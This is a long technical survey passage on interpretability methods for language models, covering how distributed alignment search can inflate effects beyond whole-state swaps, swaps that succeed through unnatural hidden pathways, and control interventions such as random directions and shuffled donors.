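Another oddity in the table is that the learned residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, has a larger effect than the entire residual stream at the same site. Such results are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as a whole-state swap. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why.

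Let z be the score of the donor's answer minus the score of the recipient's. Near the recipient's state, z changes by about w · v if the state moves by a small vector v, where w is the gradient, the list of how strongly z responds to each number in the state. This gives the first-order effects:

- whole-state swap (v = Δ): w · Δ
- swap along d (v = (d · Δ) d): (w · d)(d · Δ)

If d₁, d₂, … are a full set of perpendicular directions of length one, then the sum of (w · dᵢ)(dᵢ · Δ) over all of them is w · Δ, by the rule for dot products in coordinates. The effects of swapping each part therefore add up to the effect of swapping the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

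For example, in two dimensions, let the runs differ by Δ = (1, 0), and let z respond equally to both coordinates, with w = (1, 1).

| Swap | Effect on z |
|---|---|
| Whole state | 1 |
| Along Δ | 1 |
| Along w | 1 |
| Halfway between Δ and w | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular to the halfway direction | −0.207 |

Swapping along the halfway direction moves the state by 0.854 along the first coordinate and by 0.354 along the second. The movement along the second coordinate, in which the two runs do not differ, produces the excess. If w is (0, 1) instead, swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This has the same form as the mixture that Makelov and colleagues describe, in which the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

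The direction halfway between Δ and w has the largest first-order effect of any single direction. If the angle θ between Δ and w is less than 90 degrees, this effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of swapping the whole state. At 45 degrees the factor is 1.207. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees in the last state before the output, on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

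DAS tends to find such directions because of its loss. Suppose the donor run gives its own answer a probability of 0.6. A swap that reproduces the donor run exactly has a loss of −log 0.6, or 0.51. A swap that overshoots and raises the probability to 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Training on the usual loss therefore favours exaggeration even when a swap could copy the donor's behaviour exactly.

### Changing only the loss

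Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first swapped in the final layer's state at the last token. This is a complete site, so swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, which they call T. They trained DAS with different losses, starting each run from the same random directions.

With the usual loss, the learned direction had a larger effect than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T, depending on the model. With a squared error that is smallest when the effect equals T, the median effect was within 3.0 per cent of T. With a third loss, which compares the model's whole next-token distribution with that of the donor run, the medians were between 0.91 T and 1.06 T. The network, site and starting point were the same each time,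 so the loss accounts for the difference.

The excess usually remained in tests on new names and new prompts, since a shift that works for every name also works for unseen ones. Swapping up to 64 directions instead of one did not remove it either. It often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction.

Inside the network, they swapped states at 18,221 sites, each a combination of layer and sentence region, in six small models. Swapping only the part learned by DAS with the usual loss had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 sites. At 4,300 sites, swapping the learned part changed the answer although swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, even together with another region of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

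In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a film review calls the film sweet and says the writer cherished it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 moves the model's verdict by 0.09 T, while swapping only the learned direction moves it by 0.86 T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the recipient run, the learned direction's effect also fell to 0.09 T, so it had worked mostly by making later tokens attend more to "cherished". Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58 per cent of the excess but only about 10 per cent of the whole-state effect.

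Using a squared error does not solve this problem by itself. When the loss was set to match T at a site inside the network, swapping the learned part again had a larger effect than swapping the whole state, because a single site normally carries only part of T. The effect ended up close to that of the whole state when the loss used the whole-state effect at the same site as its target. Any loss that trains a swap at one site to reproduce the donor's complete behaviour can create the same problem, including in searches for a regime.

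### Comparing a learned part with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for every learned swap:

1. Measure the effect of a whole-state swap at the same site, both alone and as an addition to a swap of one other region in the same layer. Take the larger value and report its uncertainty.
2. Divide the learned direction's effect by this value. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training loss and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
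3. If the learned direction has an effect but the whole state has none, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention weights held fixed. For each pair of inputs, the complete check takes at most five runs with a swap, and it needs no training. For "cherished" in layer 10, the ratio is 8.5.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so the wrong direction can still pass. In the three-unit network, swapping along the misleading direction changes the output from 1 to 5, and so does swapping the whole state. The ratio of the two effects is exactly 1, so the direction passes.

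The comparison also suits only predictions that the swap will produce the donor's own answer, as in the tasks Tanyel and Ayvaz used. Copying a count while keeping the recipient's phase should produce behaviour that belongs to neither run, so a whole-state swap fails because it transfers too much. In the "p and q" network, for example, swapping the right direction reached an IIA of 100 per cent and swapping the whole state reached 75 per cent, and none of that difference is inflation. A test of a regime would probably have the same problem, since the recipient should check its own numbers rather than the donor's. Researchers could still use the third step if they can construct pairs that differ only in regime.

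### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, R, so it can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions. Networks may store some variables in curved or more tangled ways, and replacing R with a flexible invertible function, such as another neural network, could help find them. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this function can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak conditions every network aligns perfectly with every algorithm for its task. A perfect alignment would then not be evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm.

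The proof requires, among other things, that different inputs lead to different hidden states and that hidden states exist for every possible output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) summarises the conditions: the network must give the same outputs as the algorithm, be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, and have layers that lose almost no information.

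Adding three numbers i, j and k shows why such conditions are enough. If the hidden state distinguishes all inputs, a flexible function can read i, j and k from it and compute either i + j or j + k. After a swap, the function computes the total that the algorithm predicts and returns a hidden state that makes the network output this total. Both orders of addition then score 100 per cent on the same network, because the function does the adding. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already shown that many algorithms can align with one network, as Sutter and colleagues note.

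Their theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but their experiments also covered networks that do not. On the John and Mary task, flexible functions reached an IIA of 100 per cent in language models with random weights. Such functions also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task even after training. As training progressed, simpler functions were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the function therefore gives some information about the network, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a given gain in accuracy. They call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

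The theorem does not apply if only linear functions are allowed, but this restriction misses variables that a network stores in other ways. Some high scores can still be misleading. In their original paper, Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on random networks, and its IIA rose above chance once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found also come from single linear directions.

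*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but draws a different conclusion. A perfect alignment, however contrived, gives a researcher full control over the network with respect to the algorithm's variables, and the paper accepts this as implementation in a minimal sense. To explain the network, the algorithm should also predict what happens on inputs that were not used in the search. If a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces match, and really does so by comparing each pair first, the same method should work for arrows once the child can tell up from down. There is no reason to expect a function that acts as a lookup table for the original inputs to pass such a test. The paper cites evidence that variables found with linear functions help predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, for instance when a question about whether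 a price lies between two numbers changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

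## Swaps that give the right answer through the wrong mechanism

In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, a swap produced the donor's answer through a unit that is normally dormant. This is more likely when the swapped direction was found by training, but it can happen with any swap, because a swap combines values from two runs and the network may never produce that combination by itself.

### How a swap leaves the natural states

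Suppose the natural states of one class fill a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, with the donor and recipient on its edge at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the donor's first coordinate into the recipient gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives this example and proves that coordinate swaps are certain to stay inside a set of states only if the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values. The only convex shapes with this property are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The result also applies to swaps along learned directions, which are the axes of a rotated coordinate system.

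Regimes are unlikely to meet this condition. If a model starts checking only once it has a result, the checking regime never naturally occurs with a half-finished calculation, but a swap that moves only the regime could combine the two.

Copying the complete state at one token avoids the problem at that token, because the vector comes from a real run. But later layers still combine it with the recipient's states at the other tokens, and that combination may not occur in any real run.

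The same paper measures how far three common methods move a model's states:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two groups of states to a single state. The researchers used it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in 100 contexts, to change which attribute the model links to which entity.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks a state down into a few features from a large learned set and rebuilds the state from them. They compared 2,000 rebuilt states from the same model with the originals.
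- The third method was the variant of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap. Here they used 1,000 states.

They measured the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must travel to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between comparable sets of natural states, even for mean-difference patching, which usually produces the intended answer.

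### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure from the natural states is harmless if nothing downstream responds to it. Suppose the next layer uses two numbers, a and b, only to compute a − b. Adding 1 to both a and b leaves the result unchanged, however unnatural the new pair is. A departure can also be harmless if later layers depend only on the sign of a number. If that number is usually 3 for long texts and 1 for short ones, a swap may change it from 3 to 1 while the network processes a long text without affecting the output.

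A departure is harmful if it switches on a hidden pathway, which is computation that is silent on natural inputs. The paper's example is a circuit with three units, which set any negative result to zero:

- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The circuit outputs "A" if the three units sum to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Unit 3 is zero in all four.

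The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the circuit now answers "A", as intended. But units 1 and 2 are both zero, so the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which never contributes to a natural "A".

To confirm this diagnosis, the paper moves the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states, and the circuit answers "B" again. This check is weaker than it looks, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two class-A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the circuit answers "B" for that average even though it answers "A" for both states. An average of natural states can itself be unnatural, which is a problem for some of the remedies.

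A state can also be harmful when each of its values is ordinary on its own. In another of the paper's examples, the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, where h₁ and h₂ are always equal on natural inputs and so cancel. The recipient (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the donor (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the donor produces the state (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives the same output as the donor, −1, even though h₂ normally makes no difference to the result. Like Makelov and colleagues, the researchers consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice.

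A hidden pathway may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the three-unit circuit, unit 3 and a signal from the context both support a third answer, "C". The altered state produces "A" when that signal is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above 0.75. Without the intervention, the signal would have to exceed 1.25 to produce "C".

Whether a departure does harm depends on the claim. The slides for *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* contrast finding *a* pathway that does something with finding *the* pathway that does it. Using unit 3 is fine if a researcher only wants to make the three-unit circuit answer "A", but it doesn't show how the circuit normally arrives at "A". The claim that a network uses its recovered dynamics is also about how the network normally works.

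### Planting hidden pathways

In a real network, nobody knows which swaps succeeded for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore built hidden pathways into four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

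Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP at the last token, u is a fixed direction and b is a threshold. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore exactly zero on all of those prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but a swap that pushes x past the threshold switches it on. They planted 24 units at a time. Half used directions along which natural states vary strongly, so that a swap could reach the threshold by overshooting, and half used directions along which natural states hardly vary.

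The pathways came in four types, which differ in where the units send their output:

- silent: new units that act directly on the scores of words;
- hijack: one existing neuron;
- distributed: 64 existing neurons;
- in-range: 128 existing neurons, none of which may leave its natural range, so that only their combination is unnatural.

A swap is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the donor's answer with the planted pathways on but not with them off. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, some of which had no planted pathways, for comparison. The interventions included whole-state swaps, mean differences at up to five times their normal size, and several kinds of DAS.

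They first tested whether wrong-mechanism successes lie unusually far from natural states at the swapped site. They used the AUROC, the chance that a random wrong-mechanism success has a higher value on a measure than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural state had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Values below 0.5 mean the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

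Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The figures probably also depend on their mix of interventions, since many of the genuine successes came from deliberately exaggerated interventions. The same distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 when they included failed interventions and looked for those driven mainly by a pathway, but researchers draw their conclusions from the successful ones.

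Some checks rely on how far the state at the swap site is from its natural mean. The library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a component if this distance is more than 2 units in Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by its natural spread. It then labels the departure harmful if the swap's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. If the library applies this formula to a full vector of 768 numbers, the threshold is far too low, because a typical natural state would have a distance of about 28 (the square root of 768). Almost every state would be flagged, and any swap that worked well would count as harmful.

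*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions on the model Gemma 3 left the altered states nearly parallel to the originals. Interventions one token later moved states about as far but had a very different effect on the confidence the model expressed. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but a hidden pathway that responds only to changes at the earlier token would produce the same pattern.

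### Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges

Liu and Chen propose looking at what happens after the swap. Their measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), requires no knowledge of where a pathway might be:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at either end.
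2. Perform the swap and record the logit difference, LD.
3. Repeat the swap, but force every later neuron into its range for the answer that the swap produced. Call the new logit difference LD(clamped).
4. Compute HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD(clamped))) / M, where M is the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts.

If M is 3 and clamping lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, HPC is 1, which means that unnatural activity contributed as much to the swap's logit difference as a typical natural margin. If nothing downstream responds to the departure, clamping changes nothing and HPC is 0.

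The table gives the range of AUROCs for wrong-mechanism successes across all models and both tasks. A variant of HPC moves each layer's activity towards the 30 most similar natural examples before clamping it.

| Measure | Silent, hijack and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state at the site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from natural activity in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
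| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC, after moving activity towards natural examples | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

HPC's high scores in the middle column partly follow from how Liu and Chen define a wrong-mechanism success. They define it by switching the pathway off, and clamping a silent unit to its natural range of zero does almost the same thing. They treat these pathways as a sanity check and the in-range ones as the real test.

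HPC mostly fails that test because clamping cannot correct a combination of activations when each neuron is already within range. It scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The variant raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B, but on the pronoun task it scored only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2.

Results also varied between runs of the same configuration. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. So the averages over many configurations are more trustworthy than any single run.

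HPC compares a swap with natural runs that give the same answer, which is simple when the answer is "he" or "she". After a regime swap, the model writes whole sentences, so a researcher would need a set of natural checking sentences to compare against and would have to clamp neurons at every new token.

### How often learned directions use a hidden pathway

When planted pathways were present, training a direction with DAS usually found them, and a high IIA would not have revealed this. On the pronoun task, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes, for every model and every type except in-range. On the verb task, the share of such successes for the same types was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but between 47 and 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

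Liu and Chen also trained a restricted version of DAS, which could not use the 32 directions of greatest natural variation at the site or the direction that ordinary DAS had found in the unmodified model. If the genuine signal lies within these excluded directions, any success must come from elsewhere. On the pronoun task with the same three types, restricted DAS succeeded in 8 to 26 per cent of cases, and planted pathways dominated at least 76 per cent of those successes. On the verb task in the Pythia models, planted pathways dominated only 20 to 51 per cent of successes, probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions. Success in a restricted search is therefore a reason to suspect a hidden pathway, but does not prove that one exists.

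### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

Planting pathways tests what a detector can find but doesn't measure how common hidden pathways are, so Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the four models without any planted units. They added the John and Mary task for every model except Pythia-1.4B, and measured the share of successful swaps with an HPC above 1. For whole-state swaps, mean differences and ordinary DAS, that share was at most 0.8 per cent for every model and task.

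When restricted DAS excluded only the single direction of greatest variation and the ordinary DAS direction, it succeeded in 24 to 33 per cent of cases in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that genuine information often extends over more directions than a researcher removes.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the same search produced the first candidates for hidden pathways in an unmodified model. HPC was above 1 in 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task. All of these cases came from the last token at layer 20, where whole-state swaps and mean differences produced no such cases and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808. The swaps pushed normally active neurons out of their natural ranges rather than activating silent ones. At the site itself, they moved states 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural ones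 as whole-state swaps did.

Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they cannot switch off an unknown pathway to confirm the diagnosis. Clamping may also exaggerate the dependence, since later layers can react to the clamping itself.

Finding almost no cases elsewhere is reassuring only about pathways that HPC can detect. In tests with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 flagged 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes for the three visible types, but at most 2.6 per cent for in-range pathways. HPC also excludes attention and every token except the last, and in the two largest models Liu and Chen checked only every second later MLP layer. HPC could therefore miss a hidden pathway that ran through another token, as the attention effect at "cherished" did in Tanyel and Ayvaz's example.

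### Keeping swaps close to natural states

One remedy is to train the swap itself to produce natural states. The counterfactual latent loss, which *Addressing divergent representations* adapts for DAS, compares the edited state h′ with a natural state h* that already has the intended combination of values. In the counting networks, a swap that should give a recipient in the response phase a count of three would have as its target a natural state with that phase and that count. The loss is

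½ ‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*),

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. Training adds a small multiple of this to the usual DAS loss. In a Llama-based model that judges prices, this brought the edited states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

A version that applies the loss only to the learned directions also improved accuracy on unfamiliar classes in small artificial networks. In a regression over 30 trained alignments, the size of the departure accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA. But the alignments were trained with three different losses, so the departure may not have caused that variation.

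The method needs a natural example of the intended combination. Such examples were rare in the price task, so the researchers had to generate inputs to obtain them. If a regime never occurs with a half-finished calculation, researchers cannot generate an example. Averaging several natural states can produce a bad target, as it did with the two class-A states. The loss also reduces all departures from natural states alike, and Liu and Chen's results show that a state close to natural ones can still give the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

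Liu and Chen instead penalised DAS for unnatural activity in later layers, measured as the distance from the activity that normally accompanies the intended answer. In GPT-2 with planted silent, hijack or distributed pathways, the penalty lowered DAS's success rate on the pronoun task from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The share of successes that depended mainly on a planted pathway fell from at least 98.5 per cent to less than 5 per cent, so DAS could find the model's own mechanism once the penalty discouraged the shortcut.

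The penalty made restricted DAS succeed less often, but planted pathways still dominated at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes. Liu and Chen tested the penalty at only one site in GPT-2. On the pronoun task, the experiment could not show a benefit for in-range pathways, because DAS did not use them even without the penalty.

A third approach repairs a state after editing it. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on a billion residual-stream states from Llama models. A diffusion model learns what typical examples look like by learning to remove random noise from examples. To repair an edited state, they mix it in equal parts with noise, and the diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides fine detail, which the model replaces with detail typical of natural states.

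Passing ordinary states of Llama-8B through this process raised the model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder. The process also helped with steering, which adds a vector to a model's states to bring out a topic or trait. Strong steering often makes text incoherent, and repairing the steered states gave more fluent text for the same strength of effect. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the model repeat "the determination of the method for", but with the repair it produced a sentence.

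Other methods follow the shape of the natural states. If those states lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on a circle of radius 1, but the point halfway between them is only 0.71 from the centre. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to the states and moves along it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) does this for states that encode the mean of a distribution and finds that outputs stay much closer to the intended ones than with straight-line steering.

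These experiments test steering rather than swaps, and more fluent text does not show that the model used its normal mechanism. In a regime swap, Luo and colleagues' repair could also erase the difference being tested, because the diffusion model has no information about which part of the state the researcher meant to change. The diffusion model also treats each token separately, so it cannot correct a state that is plausible alone but conflicts with the recipient's earlier tokens.

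## Controls that separate a specific effect from any disturbance

A swap can mislead even in a network with no hidden pathways, because every edit disturbs the network. The disturbance alone may change an answer, garble the text or make the model ignore an instruction. Control interventions help researchers find out how much of an effect comes from the information they moved and how much almost any edit would have caused.

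### Edits that should change nothing

In a self-swap, the researcher records a state during a run and writes it back into the same place in the same run. The output should not change. If it does, the code has a fault, such as writing the state to the wrong token or to a different point in the layer from where it was recorded.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked for a fault of this kind. The last hidden state that the software returns may already have passed through the model's final normalisation, which rescales the state and multiplies each number by a learned weight. Writing this state back in before that step normalises it twice. With weights of 2 and 1, the state (3, 4) becomes (1.70, 1.13) after one normalisation and (2.35, 0.78) after two, so the ratio of the first number to the second doubles from 1.5 to 3.

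Code that writes nothing also passes a self-swap test, so researchers should pair that test with a swap at a complete site, where they know the result in advance.

Some interventions, such as edits to the features of a sparse autoencoder, pass the state through a mapping and back. The encode-decode control runs both steps without an edit, so any change in behaviour comes from the mapping. The control should show no change for distributed alignment search, because rotating a state and rotating it back restores it. A sparse autoencoder does lose information, as Luo and colleagues found when they ran this control.

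A lossy mapping can also hide a real effect. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found that a switch to English in the middle layers of a multilingual model behaves like a single direction, yet no set of autoencoder features reproduced it. They measure the autoencoder's fidelity as 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖/‖h‖, where h is the state and ĥ is its reconstruction, and treat it as a limit on what such an analysis can establish. A fidelity of 0.8 means the error is a fifth as long as the state. If two regimes differ by a tenth of the state's length, the error could hide the whole difference.

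A common remedy is to add the error h − ĥ back after the edit. Without an edit, this returns exactly h, so the control always passes. But everything the features don't represent still comes from the recipient.

### Random directions of equal size

A matched random control replaces the direction under test with a random one of equal size. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* used it to test a "reasoning vector". In *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026), the researchers gave a language model questions with their answers, once with written reasoning in between and once without, and averaged the difference between the states at the answer tokens. They then added this vector to one layer of a vision-language model, a model built from the same language model that also accepts images. These are the average accuracies on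 six benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Untreated | Random vector | Reasoning vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6 | 66.4 | 68.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 67.8 | 66.1 | 69.0 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, the random vector had almost no effect, so the size of the perturbation does not explain the reasoning vector's 1.7-point gain. In InternVL2.5, the random vector lowered the score, so the reasoning vector's advantage is 2.9 points over the random vector but only 1.2 points over no vector. Both comparisons are needed to separate the benefit of the reasoning vector from the harm done by the random one.

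Most of the random vector's harm came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it lowered InternVL2.5's accuracy from 65.6 to 58.4 per cent. The same benchmark accounted for almost half of the reasoning vector's total gain in Qwen2.5-VL. With only two answers, a vector that merely makes "yes" more likely can change accuracy a lot in either direction. One random vector per layer is too few to show how often this happens.

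Jung and colleagues found a larger effect from a random direction. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story being written by a language model will be social, meaning that it changes the relations between characters. They added the probe's direction to one layer of OLMo-3.1-32B at every generated token and compared 100 of the resulting stories with 100 untreated ones. At a strength of 16, this raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points. But a random direction of the same size lowered the share by 6.6 points, and by 7.8 points at twice the strength.

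The 95 per cent interval around the 6.6 points runs from 1.9 to 11.2. It covers only the uncertainty from the sample of 100 stories. More stories would give a more precise estimate of this one direction's effect, but they wouldn't show what another random direction would do. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control.

If the direction under test is no better than a random one, it will still have a larger effect than a single random direction half the time. The chance that it has a larger effect than all of n random directions is 1/(n + 1), so a researcher needs 19 random directions to bring this chance down to 5 per cent.

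Random directions are also a weak control. In a state of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so moving the state along it causes little change in the few directions to which later layers respond strongly. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, therefore also used a stricter control, random directions drawn to match the natural variation of the states.

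A fair control also goes through the same search as the real intervention. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 32 arithmetic word problems. It answered them either directly or with a chain of thought, meaning written-out steps. They searched for attention heads whose outputs, copied from the chain-of-thought run, moved the direct run closest to it. Then they switched these heads off while the model wrote its steps:

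| Heads switched off | Problems solved with a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| None | 21 of 32 |
| Heads found with real activations | 0 of 32 |
| Heads chosen at random | 12 of 32 |
| Heads found by a similar search with random activations | 4 of 32 |

The selected heads show a large advantage over heads chosen at random, but the advantage shrinks to four problems when they are compared with heads from a similar search. With a second selection measure, the comparison with heads from a similar search was 2 problems against 9. Searching for heads that react to an intervention seems to find sensitive heads even if the inserted values are meaningless.

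### Donors from the wrong run

A random vector differs from a real state in many ways. A shuffled donor is a real state taken from a different example, so its size is normal and its only difference is that it doesn't match the recipient.

Qian and Scherrer used shuffled donors to separate content from language. They chose sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one language pair but badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the state at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and measured how much the output overlapped with the correct English translation.

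Moving the swap from layer 15 to layer 16 raised the gain in this score from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matching donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with a shuffled donor, taken from a different sentence. The swap at layer 16 therefore did little more than switch the output to English. Without the shuffled donor, the increase could have been mistaken for evidence that the swap had copied the sentence's content. Content began to matter at layer 17, where the gain was 36.1 points with the matching donor and 31.8 with a shuffled one.

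On multiple-choice reading questions with four options, the model answered 71 per cent correctly when the researchers swapped in the matching donor's state at layer 17. With shuffled donors, it answered about 26 per cent correctly, close to guessing. The untreated model scored only 10 per cent because the researchers had selected questions it got wrong, so even a donor with no relevant information would appear to help if the untreated model were the only comparison.

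Shuffled donors can also lower the score themselves. In pairs where both runs translated into the same language, the matching donor raised the score by 1.8 points and the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4, so part of the gap comes from inserting the wrong content. The average of all the successful donors, rescaled to normal length, is a more neutral comparison, and it lowered the score by 0.3.

A swap that transfers a regime should still work when the donor state comes from a different problem. If "checking" is the same regime across problems, a checking state from another problem should make the recipient check its own calculation, while a calculating state from the recipient's own problem should not. If the effect appears only when donor and recipient share a problem, the swap probably transferred numbers or an answer rather than the regime.

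In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to answer GSM8K problems without showing any steps, and replaced the state at the last prompt token with the state of a single token from a chain of thought on the same problem. The patched model was right 62.5 per cent of the time when it wrote out full reasoning and 10.8 per cent of the time when it gave only an answer. The patch may have carried part of the solution, or it may only have caused the model to write out its reasoning. The model solves 84.6 per cent of these problems when a prompt asks it to do that. The paper lacks a control that patches in states from other problems, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

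Instead, Mehrafarin and colleagues added noise to the direction of the patched state while keeping its length. They did this for about 65,000 patches that had worked, on 100 problems:

| Cosine with the original state | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 82.5% |
| 0.50 | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 0.00 | 20.7% |

The gradual decline is good evidence that the direction matters, but the fall from 100 to 20.7 per cent exaggerates how much, because the test included only patches that had already succeeded. Across all patches, the real states worked only about a quarter of the time, and a fair comparison would test random vectors on all patches too. Mehrafarin and colleagues left out the failed patches because noise might make some of them succeed by chance, but a control needs to measure how often that happens.

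Dura and colleagues used donors from other problems. They measured the distance between the next-token probabilities of the chain-of-thought run and the direct run, on a scale from 0 to 0.693. The average distance before patching was 0.387. Copying the outputs of several heads from the same problem reduced the distance most, while copying them from a different problem had a weaker but clear effect. Random activations did not reproduce the reduction. So part of the effect carries over between problems, but because they measured only the first token of the answer, that part may only be a signal that a number comes next.

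### Changed answer formats

A direction can outperform every random vector without having the effect its label suggests. Gao and colleagues built directions from questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, with the options always lettered A, B and C in that order. A direction from "taboo" to "expected" was therefore also a direction from A to C. To separate the effect of the meaning from that of the letter, they kept each direction fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions.

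The table shows the average shift in log-likelihood towards the original letter and towards the original meaning for four models. The researchers had already subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of equal length from these values.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Push towards the letter | Push towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
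| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The steering appears to work perfectly in the original format, but in two of the other five formats it pushes the model slightly away from the intended meaning. The steering directions came from the model's state just before it answered, after it had read the options. Directions from the end of the scenario, before the options, had almost no effect on the answer letter (0.004 on a probability scale, compared with 0.218 for the later directions).

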